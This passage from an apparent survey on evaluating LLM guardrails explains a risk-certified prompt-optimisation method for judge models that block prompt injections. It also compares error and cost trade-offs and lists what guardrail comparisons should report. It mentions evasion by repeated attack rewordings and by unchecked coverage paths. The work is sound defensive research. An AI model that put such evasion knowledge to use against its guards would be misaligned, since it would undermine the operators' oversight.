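A confidence interval describes a guardrail after its developer has chosen it. In the method from *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026), the operator first sets the highest acceptable share of missed attacks. Software then searches for a guard that stays within that limit and blocks as few safe items as possible. The guards are general-purpose models that answer only "block" or "allow", so an operator has no score threshold to adjust but can change their instructions.

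The software tests each candidate prompt on attacks that it held back from the search. It uses the number of misses to calculate an upper limit on the true miss rate, which should hold with 90% confidence. If the acceptable miss rate is 1%, a single prompt would have to catch 230 held-back attacks without a miss. If the software tries 20 prompts, one of them may do well by luck, so it divides the 10% chance of error among them. Each prompt must then catch 528 attacks without a miss. Developers who try many versions of a guard and report the best one rarely make this correction.

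Jawad and colleagues' simpler method writes all 20 prompts before testing them. Their second method, CRISP, uses the test results to search for better prompts. This risks fitting the prompts to the test, so CRISP restricts the information its search receives. If a prompt's limit calculated from the training data is more cautious than its limit from the held-back attacks, the search receives only the training figure. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure, and each such release uses part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

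The table shows CRISP's results with GPT-5.4 mini as the guard on BIPIA, a dataset of texts with hidden instructions.

| Limit on missed attacks | Missed in the final test | Safe items allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 of its prompt-injection settings, while the simpler method found none in four of them. In 50 repetitions with new splits of the data and a 20% limit on missed attacks, CRISP certified a prompt 49 times, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit. They missed 9% of attacks on average, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be and probably blocks more safe items than necessary.

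The certificate covers misses but not false alarms. In the table, the FPR is between 11% and 22%, so at a prevalence of 1% only 4% to 7% of the blocked items would be attacks. An operator could reverse the method and certify the FPR instead, but limiting misses and false alarms at once remains an open problem. The certificate also holds only for the same judge model and for data like the test data, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. In an informal check, Jawad and colleagues tried up to 100 rewordings of each of 30 attacks. At least one version got past the CRISP prompt with the 10% limit for at most 7% of the attacks, compared with 80% for a prompt from an ordinary optimiser.

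Most of CRISP's computation happens before deployment. Scoring 40 prompts on BIPIA's 600 training items alone takes 24,000 model calls, and a new judge model would require a new search. Counting only the one call per check in deployment would leave out all of these search calls.

### Errors and costs in one sum

An operator who has all these figures still has to decide whether better recall is worth the extra calls. Expected loss puts them in the same unit, usually money:

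expected loss per item = π(1 − R) × L_miss + (1 − π)F × L_block + cost of the check

As before, π is the prevalence, R is the recall and F is the FPR. L_miss is the damage from missing one unsafe item, and L_block is the damage from blocking one safe item.

Most of the numbers in this example come from the tests in *ShieldAgent*. Under agent-based attacks, the single direct prompt had an FPR of 7.6% and ShieldAgent had an FPR of 5.6%. Assuming half of the trajectories were unsafe, their recalls would be 54% and 86%, respectively. The table applies these rates to 1,000 trajectories, of which 1% are unsafe.

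| | Direct | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trajectories caught, out of 10 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Safe trajectories blocked, out of 990 | 75 | 55 |
| GPT-4o queries | 1,000 | 9,500 |
| Total checking time | 1.8 hours | 8.6 hours |

ShieldAgent catches 3.2 more unsafe trajectories and raises 20 fewer false alarms, but it makes 8,500 more queries. That is about 2,600 extra queries for each additional unsafe trajectory caught. The figure would be about 3,450 if two thirds of the test trajectories were unsafe. Neither figure includes calls to ShieldAgent's local models.

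Suppose, for illustration, that each query costs $0.01 and each false block costs $1. ShieldAgent then costs $85 more than Direct in queries but saves about $20 in false blocks. It is the best choice if a miss costs more than about $20. Direct is best if a miss costs between about $16 and $20, and below that the operator would be better off with no guardrail. In practice, Direct's single query may cost more than one of ShieldAgent's because it contains the whole policy.

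Waiting time changes the result more than the price of a query does. ShieldAgent adds almost seven hours of checking per 1,000 trajectories. If a person whose time is worth $30 an hour has to wait for each check, an extra catch has to be worth about $84 instead of $20. Prevalence matters even more, since at a prevalence of 0.1% an extra catch would have to be worth about $200 even with no one waiting.

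Operators implicitly judge how much harm a miss does whenever they choose a threshold, and the break-even calculation makes that judgment explicit. Nobody knows the exact harm, since misses range from an impolite email to a leaked password and one rare disaster could outweigh everything else, but operators only need to judge whether the harm from a typical miss is above or below the break-even value. Separate calculations for minor and serious harm would handle these differences better than one average. A harder problem is that attackers react to the guardrail. They may give up or repeat an attack until it gets through, and in either case prevalence and recall no longer match their measured values.

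### What a comparison should report

| Item to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Test data and prevalence | Precision and F1 change with the share of unsafe items, and FPR changes with how suspicious the safe ones look. |
| Operating point and how the developers chose it | The same detector can have an FPR of 1% or 4%. |
| Confidence intervals, with the number of safe and unsafe items | With 50 items, a rate near one half is uncertain by about 13 points either way. |
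| Recall and FPR on each benchmark | Averages hide failures. Auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another. |
| Coverage | Recall doesn't count actions that never reach the guardrail. |
| Every model call, including local and offline ones | Moving a call to the operator's own hardware or to the preparation stage doesn't remove it. |
| Input and output tokens, and the date of the prices | Output tokens cost more and cause most of the delay, and prices change. |
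| Hardware, batch size and load | GuardReasoner-8B took 36 milliseconds per query in one paper and 792 in another. |
| P50 and P99, for the guard alone and end to end | A mean hides slow checks, and early blocks shorten episodes. |
| Named baselines, including a single direct prompt | ShieldAgent's 64.7% saving in queries is relative to a method that makes about 29 of them. |
| Absolute and relative differences | Halving an FPR of 20% spares a hundred times as many safe items as halving one of 0.2%. |

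Full reporting takes a lot of time and hardware. The embodied-agent benchmark takes up to 1,800 episodes for each guardrail and planner. At 23 seconds per episode, RoboSafe's checks alone would take more than 11 hours. A small research group can't repeat that for every competing guardrail, and measuring P99 latency under realistic load requires hardware that the group may not have.

Most rows in the table need no new experiment because the developers already have the numbers. The single direct prompt is the cheapest baseline to run. A group with little money should at least publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each benchmark. Readers can then calculate recall, FPR, confidence intervals and the precision at any prevalence.

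Companies may also object that the details reveal how their product works. This isn't convincing for error rates and latency, since Goehausen and Sousa treat Gate as a black box and still publish its recall and FPR at two thresholds and its latency up to the 99.9th percentile. Hardware and token counts are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to estimate the company's costs. A company could instead report the latency at a stated number of requests per second and the price customers pay.

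The objection is strongest for coverage, because attackers could use a list of unchecked paths. But operators need that list to close the gaps with other controls. A company could give it to customers in confidence, or let an independent evaluator measure coverage and publish only the total. Secrecy achieves little for open-source controls, because an attacker could predict the unchecked paths from the source code, as Toyoda and colleagues' tool does.
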